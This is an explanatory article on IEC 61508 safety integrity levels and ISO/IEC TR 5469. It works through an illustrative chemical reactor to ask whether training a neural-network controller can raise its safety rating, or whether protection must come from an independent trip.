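# Assurance levels for learned controllers: can training alone raise a safety rating?

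## What a safety rating measures and what a learned controller is

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with systems that must act correctly to prevent an accident, such as the system that shuts down an overheating reactor or the signalling that keeps trains apart. Its general standard is IEC 61508, which the International Electrotechnical Commission first published in 1998 and last revised in 2010. A third edition should appear in early 2027, according to The 61508 Association's *Standards Development*. The standard rates safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the strictest.

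Engineers developed this scheme for relays, sensors, valves and hand-written software. It is poorly suited to a neural network that learned to run a plant from data. Anyone who has to obtain or judge a rating for such a network needs to know whether a developer can raise the rating by training, testing and tuning the network better, or whether the gain must come from the architecture around it, above all from an independent monitor that can take over.

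### Hazards, demands and the four levels

*Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024), the Indian edition of the ISO/IEC technical report TR 5469, takes its basic vocabulary from part 4 of IEC 61508. Harm means injury to people, or damage to their health, to property or to the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous event is one that may result in harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Nobody can bring risk to zero, so engineers aim for a tolerable risk, the level that society accepts in a given setting. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) gives the example of an aircraft, whose tolerable risk can differ between commercial and military service. A safety function is an action that brings equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, to protect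 against one specific hazardous event.

As an example, a neural network controls a chemical reactor whose reaction gives off heat. (All numbers for this reactor are illustrative.) The network reads the temperatures, pressure and flows and sets the feed rate and the cooling. The hazardous event is a runaway, in which the reaction heats itself faster than the cooling can remove the heat, until the vessel bursts. A separate trip, with its own temperature sensor, logic and valve, shuts off the feed at 180 °C. The trip performs the safety function, and each time it has to act is called a demand.

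Suppose a demand comes once every two years, and the company will tolerate a burst vessel no more than once in 1,000 years. The trip must then fail on no more than one demand in 500. That figure, 0.002, is an average probability of dangerous failure on demand (PFD). It is an average because the chance that a valve has stuck unnoticed grows between tests.

A PFD suits equipment that rarely has to act. Primatech's *Changes in the Second Edition of IEC 61511* (2017), on the process industry's version of the standard, defines low demand mode as up to one demand a year and high demand mode as more than one. In continuous mode, the function runs as part of normal operation. High demand and continuous modes require a different measure, the average frequency of dangerous failure per hour (PFH). The bands below come from IEC 61508, as reproduced in Lundteigen's *Functional Safety* (2026). The risk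 reduction factor is the reciprocal of the PFD, and the last column converts the hourly rates into years of operation.

| SIL | PFD (low demand) | Risk reduction factor | PFH (high or continuous demand) | One dangerous failure in about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,000 to 110,000 years |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,100 to 11,000 years |
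| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 110 to 1,100 years |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 110 years |

The two scales roughly agree at one demand a year. At that rate, a function with a PFD of 0.01 allows 0.01 hazardous events a year, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ an hour, which is almost exactly the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2 in the PFH column.

The reactor's trip needs a PFD of 0.002, which falls under SIL 2. Each band spans a factor of ten, so a trip can meet SIL 2 and still miss the plant's target. With a demand every two years, a trip with a PFD of 0.009 would still be in the SIL 2 band but would allow a burst vessel about once in 220 years, when the target is once in 1,000. If the plant had no trip and relied on the network alone to keep the temperature down, the network would be performing a continuous safety function, and its target would come from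 the PFH column instead.

The strictest limits in the table are 10⁻⁵ on demand and 10⁻⁹ an hour. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the draft third edition of the standard's first part, describes them as what relatively complex systems can achieve at present. Some industries rule out SIL 4 as unrealistic, as Lundteigen notes, but railway signalling has many SIL 4 functions.

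### Random and systematic failure

Hardware wears out as relays corrode and sensors drift. Nobody can predict when a particular relay will fail, but enough relays in service give a dependable failure rate. Under the definition in IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure*, which comes from the technical report ISO/TR 12489, a single failure is unpredictable but the failure rate may be predictable, which makes probabilistic calculation possible.

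A systematic failure has a definite cause in the specification, design, data or software. According to ISO/TR 12489, it occurs with probability 1 whenever its triggering conditions hold. A particular combination of inputs can be enough to trigger it, and the ILO Encyclopaedia lists this among the causes. Repair does not help because a replacement part has the same flaw, which only a change to the design, manufacturing process, procedures or documentation can remove.

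In the reactor, a trip valve that sticks because of corrosion is a random failure. If an engineer set the trip at 180 °C and one recipe starts to run away at 165 °C, that is a systematic failure, and it will happen with every batch of that recipe that reaches 165 °C. Adding a second valve of the same kind for redundancy greatly lowers the chance that corrosion defeats the trip, though less so if both valves corrode from the same cause. A second trip with the same setting would not prevent the runaway.

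### Three things that people call the rating

When someone calls a component "SIL 2", they may mean the level a function requires, the failure rate it achieves, or the confidence that its parts are free enough of systematic faults. One change in the IEC draft is a clearer distinction between the required level and the achieved systematic capability, so even people who work with the standard evidently confuse the two.

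The required level comes from the risk analysis, before anyone has chosen a valve or written any code. For the reactor's trip, it is SIL 2. A better sensor makes that level easier to meet but does not change it.

The achieved failure rate is calculated mostly from hardware data. Reeve (2014), in *Systematic Capability for Elements*, shows a data sheet for a position sensor with 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous undetected failures an hour. For a single device, the PFD is usually approximated by multiplying this rate by half the time between tests. With one test a year (every 8,760 hours), that gives about 0.0092, close to the sheet's own figure of 0.0094. This is inside the SIL 2 band, but a safety function also needs logic and a valve, whose PFDs add to the sensor's. The sensor alone would use up 94% of the PFD that SIL 2 allows, so the complete function would end up in SIL 1 unless the other parts were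 extraordinarily reliable. A final SIL therefore belongs to a whole function, and the IEC draft does not provide one for a part.

A part can have a systematic capability, rated from SC 1 to SC 4. The rating measures confidence that the part's integrity against systematic faults meets the requirements of the matching SIL, for a stated function, as long as the user follows the safety manual. Reeve's example is a temperature sensor with SC 2 for measuring 0 to 100 °C to within 2 °C. The sensor has no systematic capability for measuring 180 °C, however well it might do so, because that temperature is outside the stated range.

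A manufacturer can earn a systematic capability in three ways. The usual one is to follow the standard's development lifecycle, with its prescribed techniques and documents. The second is to argue from a record of successful use, and the third is for software that already exists. The prescribed techniques are more demanding at higher levels. For validating a system, the standard highly recommends functional testing at every SIL. It makes no recommendation on statistical testing at SIL 1 and SIL 2, but recommends it at SIL 3 and SIL 4. Project management and documentation are mandatory at every SIL and must be more thorough at SIL 3 and SIL 4.

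These requirements exist because nobody can in general quantify the probability of systematic failure. The IEC draft acknowledges this, and allows a developer who has met all the requirements to claim the target figure anyway. A SIL 2 claim for conventional software therefore means that people built it in the way the standard requires at SIL 2 and an assessor agreed that they had, not that somebody ran the program through thousands of demands and counted fewer than one failure in a hundred. Levels are also useful alongside the numbers, according to Lundteigen, because a PFD tells an engineer little about how to structure software or organise the work, and it leaves out some kinds of failure.

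### The scales of other industries

The safety rating for cars is the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) of ISO 26262, for machines it is the performance level (PL) of ISO 13849, and for civil aircraft it is the development assurance level (DAL). *Rationale*, a guide from the chip maker Microchip, compares these ratings by frequency of dangerous failure.

| Dangerous failures per hour | SIL | PL | ASIL | DAL |
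|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | none | a | none | D, E |
| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1 | b, c | none | C |
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 2 | d | none | C |
| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3 | e | B, C | B |
| 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 4 | none | D | B |
| below 10⁻⁹ | none | none | none | A |

The table is only a rough guide to strictness, because these ratings are not equivalent. ASIL D is comparable to SIL 4 by failure rate, yet engineers commonly pair it with SIL 3. *When Automotive Safety Meets Machinery Safety* rejects any one-to-one match between ASIL D, SIL 3 and PL e, because the schemes derive their levels differently and expect different architecture and validation. A supplier moving a part from one industry to another should expect a formal gap analysis.

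The DAL column is the least reliable. An aviation level depends on the severity of the outcome, from A for catastrophic to E for no safety effect, as Rapita Systems' *What's the difference between SIL and DAL* explains, and it prescribes how rigorous development must be. Aviation sets numerical targets separately, and Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, notes that conventional practice applies them only to hardware. The guidelines for aircraft software deliberately avoid failure probabilities. Pai, who works at NASA's Ames Research Center, expects regulators to depart from this for machine learning and ask for both a development level and a numerical target.

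### What a learned controller is

A conventional reactor controller might compare the temperature with a set value and adjust the cooling using a formula with three constants that an engineer chooses. A learned controller also turns measurements into commands, but a machine-learning procedure fits its formula. If the formula is a neural network, it may have thousands or millions of constants, called parameters.

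In outline, developers using reinforcement learning build a simulator of the reactor and write a reward, a score that rises with yield and falls with overheating. The network starts with arbitrary parameters and runs simulated batches. After each round, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make commands that led to more reward more likely. This cycle often repeats millions of times. The result is what control engineers call a control law, a rule that maps observed states to actions. In supervised learning, the main alternative, developers fit the network to examples of correct commands, perhaps from the logs of skilled operators, instead of using a reward.

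Testing means running the finished network on cases it did not train on and measuring how well it performs. Testing does not change the network, but developers act on the results by collecting more data, training for longer, or tuning. Tuning includes adjusting the set-up, such as the size of the network or how heavily the reward penalizes overheating, and training an existing network further on new data (fine-tuning). These changes produce different parameters, and therefore a different controller.

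In a specified program, a programmer turns written requirements into code, and a reviewer can trace a rule such as "above 180 °C, close the feed valve" to the line that implements it. A network has no such line, since its behaviour results from the data, reward and training procedure that its developers specify. The text that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted describes the behaviour of such functions as defined less by specification and more by observed data, and concludes that the usual list of measures against systematic failure needs extending.

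More training can also make a controller worse at handling dangerous states. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) notes that these states are rare, so even a representative training set may contain few of them, and warns that a model can learn incidental details of its examples. According to TR 5469, reinforcing a model with an increasing number of common cases can steer it away from rare but equally real ones.

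Suppose that one in 10,000 of the reactor's states is the beginning of a runaway and the rest are routine. Retraining cuts the controller's error rate on routine states from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, but raises it on early runaways from 1 in 10 to 1 in 2. The average error rate falls almost tenfold, from 1.001% to 0.105%, even though the controller is now five times as likely to mishandle an early runaway.

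### Why a network's errors are systematic

These errors look random to operators. The network might give a sensible command at 151.2 °C and a poor one at 151.3 °C, and operators could not predict where the change would occur. Real measurements almost never repeat exactly, so operators rarely see the same mistake twice.

Pai takes the puzzle apart. Once training has ended and the parameters stay fixed, a network is a fixed function: the same input gives the same output every time. Whether it is right or wrong on that input is settled too. The only thing left to chance is which inputs turn up. The probability of failure is then

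P(failure) = Σₓ 1(x) · P(x)

where P(x) is the probability that input x occurs, and 1(x) equals 1 if the network's output for x is wrong and 0 if it is right. Training determines the first factor, and the world supplies the second.

The failure probability therefore depends on both the network and the inputs it receives. Suppose the reactor's network gives bad commands only when the feed is cold and the catalyst is fresh, and that this combination makes up one in 10,000 of its inputs. If a new supplier delivers colder feed and the share rises to one in 100, the failure probability rises a hundredfold, even though the network's parameters are unchanged. A controller's commands also help determine which states the reactor visits next, so retraining changes both the network's behavior and the inputs it receives. This complication is mostly absent from Pai's own case, a network that spots no-entry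 signs for taxiing aircraft.

A fixed network's errors count as systematic under the standard because they have a definite cause that only a change to the design, or to the process behind it, can remove. Ten copies of the reactor's network would all make the same mistake when given the same readings, whereas corroding relays fail at different times. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) holds instead that all models based on machine learning are stochastic by nature and therefore subject to random errors, and *VEDLIoT* (2022) holds that deep learning has overturned the old assumption that software contains only systematic faults. Chance does enter training through the starting parameters and the order of the data, and a network comes with no guarantee of doing what its developers intended, but neither fact makes a fixed network's errors random in the standard's sense.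 The exceptions are networks that keep learning in service or choose their actions at random, and faults in the underlying hardware, such as a bit that radiation flips in memory.

Pai and Khlaaf both treat software failures as systematic, but Pai is willing to calculate a probability. Khlaaf's *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023) concludes that measuring software safety through random failures is technically infeasible and a poor way to find the design flaws that matter. Pai's definition seems sound, as long as readers apply the result only to the distribution of inputs it was calculated for. Khlaaf's warning applies if someone copies the result onto a data sheet as though it described physical wear.

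### Which of the three can training move?

The required level depends on the plant's hazards and on how often demands arise. Training cannot change the hazards, though a steadier controller might cause fewer demands. Training does change the achieved failure rate, for better or worse, but the new rate is hard to demonstrate when the target is one dangerous failure in hundreds or thousands of years. The main dispute is about systematic capability, which rests on confidence in how people specified, built and checked a part. A learned controller has no detailed specification of its behaviour to check against. The dispute is whether better data, training and testing can give an assessor that confidence, within the limits that the standards set for AI, or whether it has to come from a separate component that is not learned.

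## Deciding which part of the system must carry the rating

A network needs a systematic capability only if the plant relies on it for a safety function. So before debating how well the network was trained, engineers have to decide which parts of the plant will provide the protection, and the network may not be one of them. IEC 61508 calls this step allocation and places it between the hazard analysis and the design of the safety systems.

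### From a hazard to a required level

In process plants, the analysis usually starts with a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a workshop for the people who design, run and maintain the plant. As Lundteigen describes it, they go through the plant section by section and combine a process parameter, such as pressure, with guidewords such as "more", "less" or "reverse". For each combination they ask what could cause it, what would follow and what already guards against it. In the reactor, "more pressure" leads to the runaway, which the network can start by cooling too little or feeding too fast.

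The analysis has to cover the controller as well as the vessel. The final draft of the standard's first edition (IEC, 1997) requires engineers to look for the hazards of the equipment and its control system together, especially in abnormal or infrequent modes of operation. In the draft's example, engineers have considered a valve failing open or failing closed, but the detailed design of the control system then reveals that the valve can also oscillate, which adds another way for an accident to happen. Such surprises seem more likely with a neural network, because nobody wrote down its behaviour in advance. A team that lists only "coolant too low" and "feed too high" could miss the hazard of a network that swings between extremes.

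The numbers here are again illustrative. The earlier calculation assigned the company's whole allowance, one burst vessel in 1,000 years, to the runaway and assumed a demand every two years. A proper analysis has to derive both the runaway's share and the demand rate. Vessels also burst because of corrosion or an outside fire, so the company reserves half of the allowance for other causes. That leaves 5 × 10⁻⁴ a year, or one burst in 2,000 years, for overpressure from a runaway. Trial runs suggest that the first version of the network will let the temperature reach the trip's setting 12 times a year.

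The trip faces 12 demands a year, which is high demand mode, so its target should be a rate of dangerous failures per hour rather than a PFD. If the trip broke, the next demand would arrive within about a month, probably well before the next annual test. Nearly every dangerous failure of the trip would therefore lead to one burst vessel, so the trip may fail dangerously no more than 5 × 10⁻⁴ times a year. Dividing by 8,760 hours gives 5.7 × 10⁻⁸ an hour, which is SIL 3. Dividing 5 × 10⁻⁴ by 12 instead would give a PFD of about 4 × 10⁻⁵ and wrongly suggest that the trip needs SIL 4.

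The trip provides all of the required risk reduction because the reactor has no other protection. Plants often divide it among several safeguards. In Lundteigen's example, the outlet valve of a separator tank wrongly closes once a year, and the tank needs a risk reduction factor of 1,000. An instrumented shutdown provides a factor of 100, which makes it SIL 2, and a mechanical relief valve provides the remaining factor of 10. The relief valve gets no SIL because the functional safety standards do not cover purely mechanical equipment.

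When an accident has several possible causes and several layers of protection, engineers use a layer of protection analysis (LOPA). They multiply the frequency of each cause by the failure probability of every layer that could stop it, add up the results and compare the total with the tolerable rate. In Lundteigen's LOPA, the existing layers allow an accident once in 833 years, against a target of once in 10,000. Adding another shutdown function with a probability of failure on demand of 0.05, which is only SIL 1, reduces the rate to about once in 16,700 years.

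### Where the network sits

ISO/IEC's technical report TR 5469 (2024) classifies AI by its role in the system. Usage level A1 covers AI that is part of a safety-related system and can make that system's decisions automatically. A network that replaced the reactor trip's logic and decided when to close the feed valve would be at this level. It would have to meet the trip's SIL, and its developers would need to show a matching systematic capability. Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig (2024), in *AI and Functional safety*, expect such designs only in rare cases. They propose adding steps to the safety lifecycle that existing functional safety standards do not cover, including data preparation, training, monitoring for drift in service, and a separate analysis of the risks that the AI introduces.

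At usage level A2, the AI is still part of the safety-related system but makes no automatic decisions. A typical use is diagnostics, where a network might compare the trip's temperature sensors and alert a technician when one drifts. The engineers who calculate the PFD largely decide how much the trip's rating depends on the network. Suppose the sensors contribute 0.004 to the PFD. If the engineers halve this because they expect the network to catch half of the faults between tests, the rating depends partly on the network. If they leave the figure at 0.004, the calculation still holds when the network misses a fault. TR 5469 allows for this difference, since the evaluation can change with how critical the diagnostic is to safety.

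Level C covers AI that is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, and the report's example is a technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system. The reactor's network, as its ordinary process controller, belongs here. It could not be at level D, which requires enough segregation to rule out any effect on the safety function. A network that only schedules deliveries might qualify for that. (Level B is for AI used only as a development tool.)

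A controller can stay at level C only if something else can protect the plant. In many machines and in railway signalling, safety depends on control functions that run all the time, and Lundteigen counts these as part of functional safety. The reactor's network needs no SIL while an independent trip protects the reactor. If the company removed that trip, the same network, with its parameters unchanged, would need SIL 3 in continuous mode, because it would have to keep its own dangerous failures below 5.7 × 10⁻⁸ an hour.

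### What better training does for the trip

The developers now retrain the network on many more simulated upsets and penalise overheating more heavily. Demands on the trip fall from 12 a year to 0.1 a year, or one every ten years. Demonstrating this on a single reactor would take decades, but we assume for now that the company has the evidence. The trip now operates in low demand mode and needs a PFD of 5 × 10⁻⁴ divided by 0.1, or 5 × 10⁻³, which falls within SIL 2.

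The company can now buy or build a trip to SIL 2 instead of SIL 3, although the network still has no SIL. This is legitimate, since according to a note in the 1997 draft, it may be appropriate to reduce the demand rate by giving the control system a lower failure rate than normal, particularly where a plant needs very high safety integrity.

However, the trip's failure limit loosens by less than the network improves. Demands fell by a factor of 120, but with one test a year, a PFD of 5 × 10⁻³ allows the trip about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures an hour, only 20 times the earlier limit. The trip also depends more on its tests. When demands came every month, a stuck valve could not stay hidden for long, although the plant might discover it only when the trip failed to respond to a demand. When demands come ten years apart, the plant has to rely on scheduled tests to find the fault. Testing every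 two years instead of every year would double the PFD to 0.01, which is outside the SIL 2 band.

The calculation also assumes that the trip will work as well on the remaining demands as it did on the old ones. Training removes the upsets that the network has learned to handle, so the rest may be unusual, such as a faster reaction or a recipe that runs away below 180 °C. If pressure builds faster than the valve can close in one of every 20 remaining upsets, the trip will fail on at least 5% of demands, however reliable its hardware, which is ten times what the plant can tolerate. A good record from the old network's frequent and mostly routine upsets would be weak evidence that the trip will do better than this.

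### Where the credit stops

IEC 61508 limits what anyone may claim for a controller without a safety rating. Without that limit, every tenfold cut in demands would make the trip's target ten times easier, and a company could keep training the network until the trip hardly mattered.

Clause 7.5.2.4 of the 1997 draft sets four conditions for leaving such a controller unrated:

- Data must support the dangerous failure rate that the company claims for it.
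- The claimed rate must be no lower than 10⁻⁵ an hour.
- Engineers must identify all its reasonably foreseeable dangerous failure modes and take them into account in the safety requirements.
- It must be separate and independent from the systems that protect the plant.

A rate of 10⁻⁵ an hour is 0.088 a year. The retrained network, at 0.1 demands a year, is already only slightly above that rate. The table shows how further training affects the trip.

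| Demands a year caused by the network | Lowest rate the company may claim | Required of the trip | SIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | PFH of 5.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | PFD of 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 3 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | PFD of 1.7 × 10⁻³ | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | PFD of 5 × 10⁻³ | 2 |
| 0.01 | 0.088 | PFD of 5.7 × 10⁻³ | 2 |
| 0.001 | 0.088 | PFD of 5.7 × 10⁻³ | 2 |

Another hundredfold improvement, from 0.1 demands a year to 0.001, relaxes the trip's target by only 14%.

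The draft puts the limit at 10⁻⁵ because that is the upper edge of the SIL 1 band. A company that claimed a lower rate would be claiming SIL 1 performance for a controller without doing the work SIL 1 requires. The control systems guidance from HSE, the British safety regulator, also uses this threshold: if a company claims a rate below 10⁻⁵ an hour to show that a risk is tolerable, the controller "provides safety functions, and is safety related".

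Suppose the company wants to use only a SIL 1 trip. The trip's PFD could then be 0.01 or more, so the network may cause at most 0.05 demands a year, or 5.7 × 10⁻⁶ an hour. That claim is inside the SIL 1 band, and under the draft the network would have to meet the standard's requirements for SIL 1. The company can avoid the dispute about whether training can give a network systematic capability only until it makes such a claim.

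A relief valve would achieve the same result more easily, without requiring a rating for the network. If the valve were large enough to handle a runaway and failed on no more than one demand in ten, the trip's required PFD would rise from 5 × 10⁻³ to 5 × 10⁻², which is SIL 1.

The limit applies to what the company may claim, and the real plant can be safer than the claim. If the network actually causes one demand in 100 years and the trip has a PFD of 5 × 10⁻³, the vessel will burst about once in 20,000 years. The added safety is worth having, and the plant also loses less production to shutdowns, but the trip still needs SIL 2.

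The condition on evidence may be harder for a learned controller to meet than the limit itself. The draft accepts three kinds of evidence: operating experience with the control system in a similar application, a reliability analysis that follows a recognised procedure, or an industry database on generic equipment. A database will not contain this network. A conventional reliability analysis can cover the computer that runs the network, but it is little help in judging whether the network's commands are right. That leaves operating experience, and after every retraining it is uncertain whether the earlier experience still applies.

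The limit has been in the standard since the first edition and will probably stay in the third, since IEC does not mention it in its list of significant technical changes. Voting on the new edition closed on 13 November 2026. The draft also renumbers clauses, so anyone who cites 7.5.2.4 should check the number against the edition in use.

A different limit applies when the controller responds to an upset it did not cause. Suppose the reactor's coolant pump fails once in ten years. The network might detect the rising temperature and cut the feed before the trip acts, and a LOPA can credit it for that. The process industry's IEC 61511 caps the credit at a factor of ten. (IEC (2026) still lists the 2016 edition of its first part, with a 2017 amendment, as current.) The reasoning is similar. Lundteigen explains that nobody can argue that an ordinary control system is more reliable than the minimum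 for a safety function, which is a PFD of 0.1, the highest in the SIL 1 band.

So even if the network handles 99 of 100 simulated pump failures, the engineers may assume only that it handles nine in ten. Pump failures then add 0.01 demands a year to the 0.1 that the network itself causes, so the trip needs a PFD of 4.5 × 10⁻³. Without credit for the network, the trip would need a PFD of 2.5 × 10⁻³. A similar limit applies to human operators. HSE's typical failure probability for an operator who must respond correctly on demand is also 0.1, and if a company claims anything better for an alarm system, including its operator, that system becomes safety-related too.

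### Double counting and shared sensors

The two limits are easy to confuse, which can lead engineers to count the same risk reduction twice. An engineer might start from the 0.1 demands a year that remain after retraining, then multiply by 0.1 because the network corrects nine upsets in ten. This gives 0.01 demands a year, a PFD of 0.05 and a SIL 1 trip. But the starting figure already excludes the upsets that the network corrected. Demands will still come at 0.1 a year, and with that trip the vessel will burst about once in 200 years, ten times as often as the company tolerates. Under Lundteigen's rule for LOPA, a control system gets no credit in a sequence of events that it started, so the second reduction is not allowed.

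The same mistake is harder to spot with the coolant pump. If the engineer takes the frequency of pump failures from maintenance records, crediting the network is legitimate. If the frequency comes from the trip's log, it already excludes the failures that the network handled, so crediting the network counts its effect twice.

To save money, a designer might let the network and the trip read the same temperature sensor. If the sensor reads too low, the network reduces the cooling, the reactor heats up, and the trip does not react. Because a single fault has both caused the demand and disabled the protection, multiplying the demand rate by the trip's PFD no longer gives the accident rate. Sharing the sensor also breaks the draft's condition that the controller be separate and independent. A controller that fails any of the four conditions must be treated as safety-related, so the network may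 now need a rating.

Separate sensors are not always enough to make two systems independent. Under the draft, engineers can treat protective systems as independent in the allocation if the systems work in different ways, use different types of equipment, are physically separate, and do not share parts, services such as power supplies, or procedures for operation, maintenance and testing. Otherwise, an analysis has to show that they are independent enough. These conditions are also useful for checking a controller and its trip. Shared procedures are easy to overlook. If a technician calibrates both temperature sensors against the same faulty instrument, both will be wrong in the same direction. A learned controller and its trip might also share a simulator. If engineers chose the trip's 180 °C setting with the simulator used to train the network, an error in the simulated reaction could make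 the network run the reactor too hot and the trip act too late.

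## Finding out what the standards allow

The company can leave the network unrated as long as an independent trip protects the reactor. The standards become an obstacle if the network has to decide when the trip should close the feed valve, or keep the reactor safe without any trip. In the illustrative plant, those roles need SIL 2 or SIL 3. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, still in force, has one line about AI in its software requirements, and engineers disagree about what that line covers.

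### One line in the 2010 edition

Part 3 of IEC 61508 covers software. Its Annex A lists techniques for each stage of development and grades them at every SIL as highly recommended, recommended, neutral or not recommended. The table for software architecture includes "artificial intelligence – fault correction". According to *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post from the chip maker Analog Devices, its grade is neutral at SIL 1 and "not recommended" at every higher level.

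A developer may use a technique that the standard marks "not recommended", but must set out the reasons during safety planning and get the assessor to agree to them. A developer who leaves out a highly recommended technique must also say why, as Omron's *Is it necessary to choose techniques and measures from those recommended* explains for the hardware part of the standard.

Safety planning for a learned controller usually starts before anyone has trained the final network, so the company cannot yet point to good test results. It has to explain how the design will cope with the network's mistakes and what evidence will show that they are rare enough. An assessor will probably find it easiest to accept that a conventional component will catch the mistakes, in which case much of the safety comes from the architecture.

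### Two readings of the entry

Many authors take the line to cover AI in general. Analog Devices treats it as guidance against any use of AI above SIL 1. *Artificial intelligence for safety critical system* (Perez Cerrolaza et al., 2023) cites IEC 61508 and CENELEC, the European committee for electrical standards, as not recommending AI techniques for safety-critical systems. It attributes this to AI's "black box" nature and the difficulty of specifying, testing and verifying it. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) describes IEC 61508 as practically forbidding AI in many critical infrastructures.

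That last charge is too strong, because the entry restricts only software that is part of a safety-related system. The paper's example is AI that would reduce the carbon emissions of coal-fired power plants. A network that adjusts the burners to save fuel would normally be a process controller. If separate equipment protects the boiler, the plant can use the network without a SIL under the four conditions for unrated controllers.

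The narrower reading starts from the words "fault correction". Nearly all the neighbouring rows are ways to detect faults or keep operating despite them, such as error-detecting codes, diverse monitors, retrying a failed operation and graceful degradation. Part 7 of the standard describes each technique, and Analog Devices quotes its statement that AI can support supervisory actions "in a very efficient way in diverse channels of a system". According to the same description, the AI's rules should come directly from the specification, so that engineers can check them against it. This fits the rule-based expert systems of the 1990s, but nobody can derive a neural network's parameters from a specification in that way.

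Under this interpretation, the entry covers a network that detects a faulty temperature sensor and substitutes its own estimate, but not one that sets the cooling.

The narrower reading fits the text better, but it may not persuade an assessor. If the standard advises against AI for the limited job of correcting faults, an assessor can reasonably ask why AI should be acceptable for a whole safety function. The technical report TR 5469, in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, does not settle the question. It notes that the entry is under review for future editions, as is the next row, on dynamic reconfiguration, which it connects with robots that adjust their own parameters as they learn in service.

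### The rest of the software requirements

Even if the assessor accepts the narrower reading, the network must still satisfy the rest of Part 3, which was written for programs that people can read line by line. Annex A of TR 5469 assesses how each technique in the tables carries over to AI. The usual techniques work for code that is the same in every application, such as the libraries that do a network's arithmetic, but the results for the trained model are mixed.

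| Technique in IEC 61508-3 | How it carries over to a trained network |
|---|---|
| Tracing system safety requirements forward to software safety requirements | Difficult where nobody can fully specify what the network must recognise |
| Coding standards | Very difficult |
| Running every statement and branch in tests | Possible for the code that describes the network, but adequate coverage of the inputs is hard to achieve |
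| Limits on module size | Possible, if engineers count nodes, layers or connections instead of lines |
| Formal verification | Possible to some extent, but hardly for a whole AI system |
| Probabilistic testing | Applicable, with a target probability and a systematically specified test set |
| Black-box, boundary-value and stress testing | Applicable |

Techniques that treat the software as a closed box carry over best to learned controllers. Those that depend on a person reading and understanding the design carry over much less well, yet much of an assessor's confidence in conventional software comes from them.

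Test coverage is one technique that still applies to neural networks but loses most of its value. In a conventional program, a test suite that runs every branch has at least exercised every rule the programmer wrote. A simple neural network performs the same multiplications and additions for every input, so a single test with one combination of temperature, pressure and flow may run every line of its code and let the developer report 100% coverage.

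The difficulty of specification varies more between applications. TR 5469 gives the example of a car that must detect all pedestrians. Engineers would have to define every way a pedestrian can appear, including a person in a wheelchair. The reactor is easier to specify because the danger depends on temperature and pressure, which engineers can measure. They could require, for instance, that the network never reduce the cooling while the temperature is above 170 °C and rising. This requirement does not describe everything the network should do, but an assessor can trace it to the hazard and check it.

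### Classes of AI technology

TR 5469 combines a usage level with a technology class. The usage level, from A1 to D, depends on the AI's role in the plant. The technology class, one of three, depends on whether anyone knows how to show that the AI is safe.

- Class I is technology that developers can build and review using existing functional safety standards.
- Class II is technology for which those standards are not enough, but for which developers can identify additional requirements and methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction.
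- Class III is technology for which developers can do neither.

TR 5469 offers the following combinations as an example of how to classify AI.

| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, B1, B2 and C | Existing risk reduction concepts can be applied | An appropriate set of requirements, made up of existing concepts and additional measures | No suitable properties and methods known in 2024 |
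| D | Existing concepts apply | Existing concepts apply | Existing concepts apply |

A footnote adds that, at every level except D, the AI may learn only during development. A reactor network that kept adjusting its parameters in service would therefore be outside the scheme, even as an ordinary process controller at level C.

The table does not mention SILs. TR 5469 sets no maximum level for class II, and it treats the safety level a system must achieve as independent of whether the system uses AI. Under this scheme, a class II network could in principle hold SIL 3 if its developers found methods adequate for that level, while a class III network could not hold even SIL 1.

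The class also does not measure how well a network performs. Suppose one version of the reactor's network gives a bad command in 1 of 100 test cases, and a retrained version does so in 1 of 10,000. If the developers use the same methods to build and check both, the two versions belong to the same class. A smaller network with a worse score could even belong to a better class than a large one, because a verification tool can analyse the smaller network completely. Developers can make a network easier to analyse by keeping it small or by rewarding smooth behaviour during training, but further training for a better average score does not improve its class.

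Different parts of one AI system can belong to different classes. TR 5469 puts the C++ libraries underneath a neural network in class I, while a deep learning model is more likely to be in class II or III. It also names a certified product, TensorRT, which converts a trained model into a form that runs efficiently. A supplier can truthfully advertise a certified engine even if the model's commands are wrong, because the certificate covers only how the engine runs the model.

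### How a network gets into class II

Annex B of TR 5469 works through two examples. One is a robot that carries materials around a warehouse. Cameras send images to a neural network, which estimates the distance to each point in view. Other software turns the distances into a three-dimensional scene and checks whether anything is too close. If something is, the robot makes a protective stop. Only the distance estimate comes from a learned component, and existing standards cover the rest of the chain. The other example is a neural network that uses camera images to perceive a car's surroundings. Both networks are at usage level A1, and TR 5469 puts them in class II.

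To justify class II, the developers first choose the properties that the network needs. For the robot, these include robustness to disturbed images and the ability to cope when the warehouse differs from the training environment. The developers then work out which stages each property matters in (acquiring data, learning from it, or producing outputs) and find methods and criteria for each combination of property and stage. An annex to Part 3 of IEC 61508, on the properties that support systematic capability, describes a similar approach for ordinary software.

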